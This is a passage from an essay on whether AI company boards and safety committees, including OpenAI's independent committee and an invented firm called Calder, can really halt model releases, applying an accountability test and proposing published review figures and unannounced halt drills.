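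A count of refusals would be much less useful. In the earlier invented example, the well-informed board refused 60 of the 955 models that leadership cleared, or about 6 per cent. At that rate, a board would approve 20 releases in a row about 27 per cent of the time, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a board is passive.

A high count would not be very reassuring either. The well-informed board's 60 refusals included 3 of the 5 dangerous models and 57 safe ones. A poorly informed board that wrongly refused the same number of safe models, but caught only one dangerous model in ten, would refuse 57 or 58 models in total. Outsiders who saw only the totals could hardly tell the two boards apart. They would need to know why each board refused, and whether later tests supported its reasons.

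### Applying the "Who Can Say No?" test

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for anyone who claims to control a frontier AI system. To pass, the claimant must name a person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and provide a number others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The claimant must also describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or else admit that neither has happened.

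OpenAI's independent committee meets the requirement for a date because OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2024, and the California memorandum recording its power to halt releases is dated 27 October 2025.

It only partly meets the requirement for a name. O'Brien noted that the memorandum named only Kolter and California's attorney general. But Rosenbacke and colleagues require the name of the person who was responsible for a particular decision, not a committee or a job title. OpenAI's safety announcements for Astra do not name anyone as having approved its release. Under the Preparedness Framework, that person should be Altman or someone he chose.

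The committee fails the other two requirements. There is no public record of how many releases it has reviewed, changed or stopped, or of how long members had to read the evidence. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted anything, so the public has neither an example of a halt nor an admission that there has been none, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept instead. They also exclude anyone who can only request a delay, and Kolter described the committee's work as requesting delays. The committee's written power to halt releases is stronger than that, and it would help if Kolter described it that way.

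Leadership has a clearer record than the board of stopping a release, because it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on a known date and for stated reasons. This shows that leadership can restrain itself, but a board veto is meant for cases where leadership does not.

The test has weaknesses. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not prove that their measures will work. A careful committee would fail the test if it kept everything secret, and a committee could pass without being careful by naming its chair and ordering a trivial change every few months. The researchers prefer counting decisions that changed after a challenge to counting stops, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

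The committee could publish figures on its reviews without giving up much confidentiality. Once a year, it could report that it had reviewed, say, fourteen releases, asked for changes to three and halted none, which would reveal nothing about how the models work. With so few releases, readers might guess which three it meant, so the committee could publish the figures a year late, when knowing this would matter less to competitors.

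The committee at Calder, the invented company, could also test its power without waiting for a dangerous model. It could order a halt on the morning of a harmless software update, without warning staff, while an outside observer watches. If staff stop the update within the hour, the order works. If they launch it anyway because nobody knows whether the committee's instruction outranks the chief executive's, the directors have found a serious fault at little expense. The drill would not show whether the directors would give the same order if it cost Calder $400 million.
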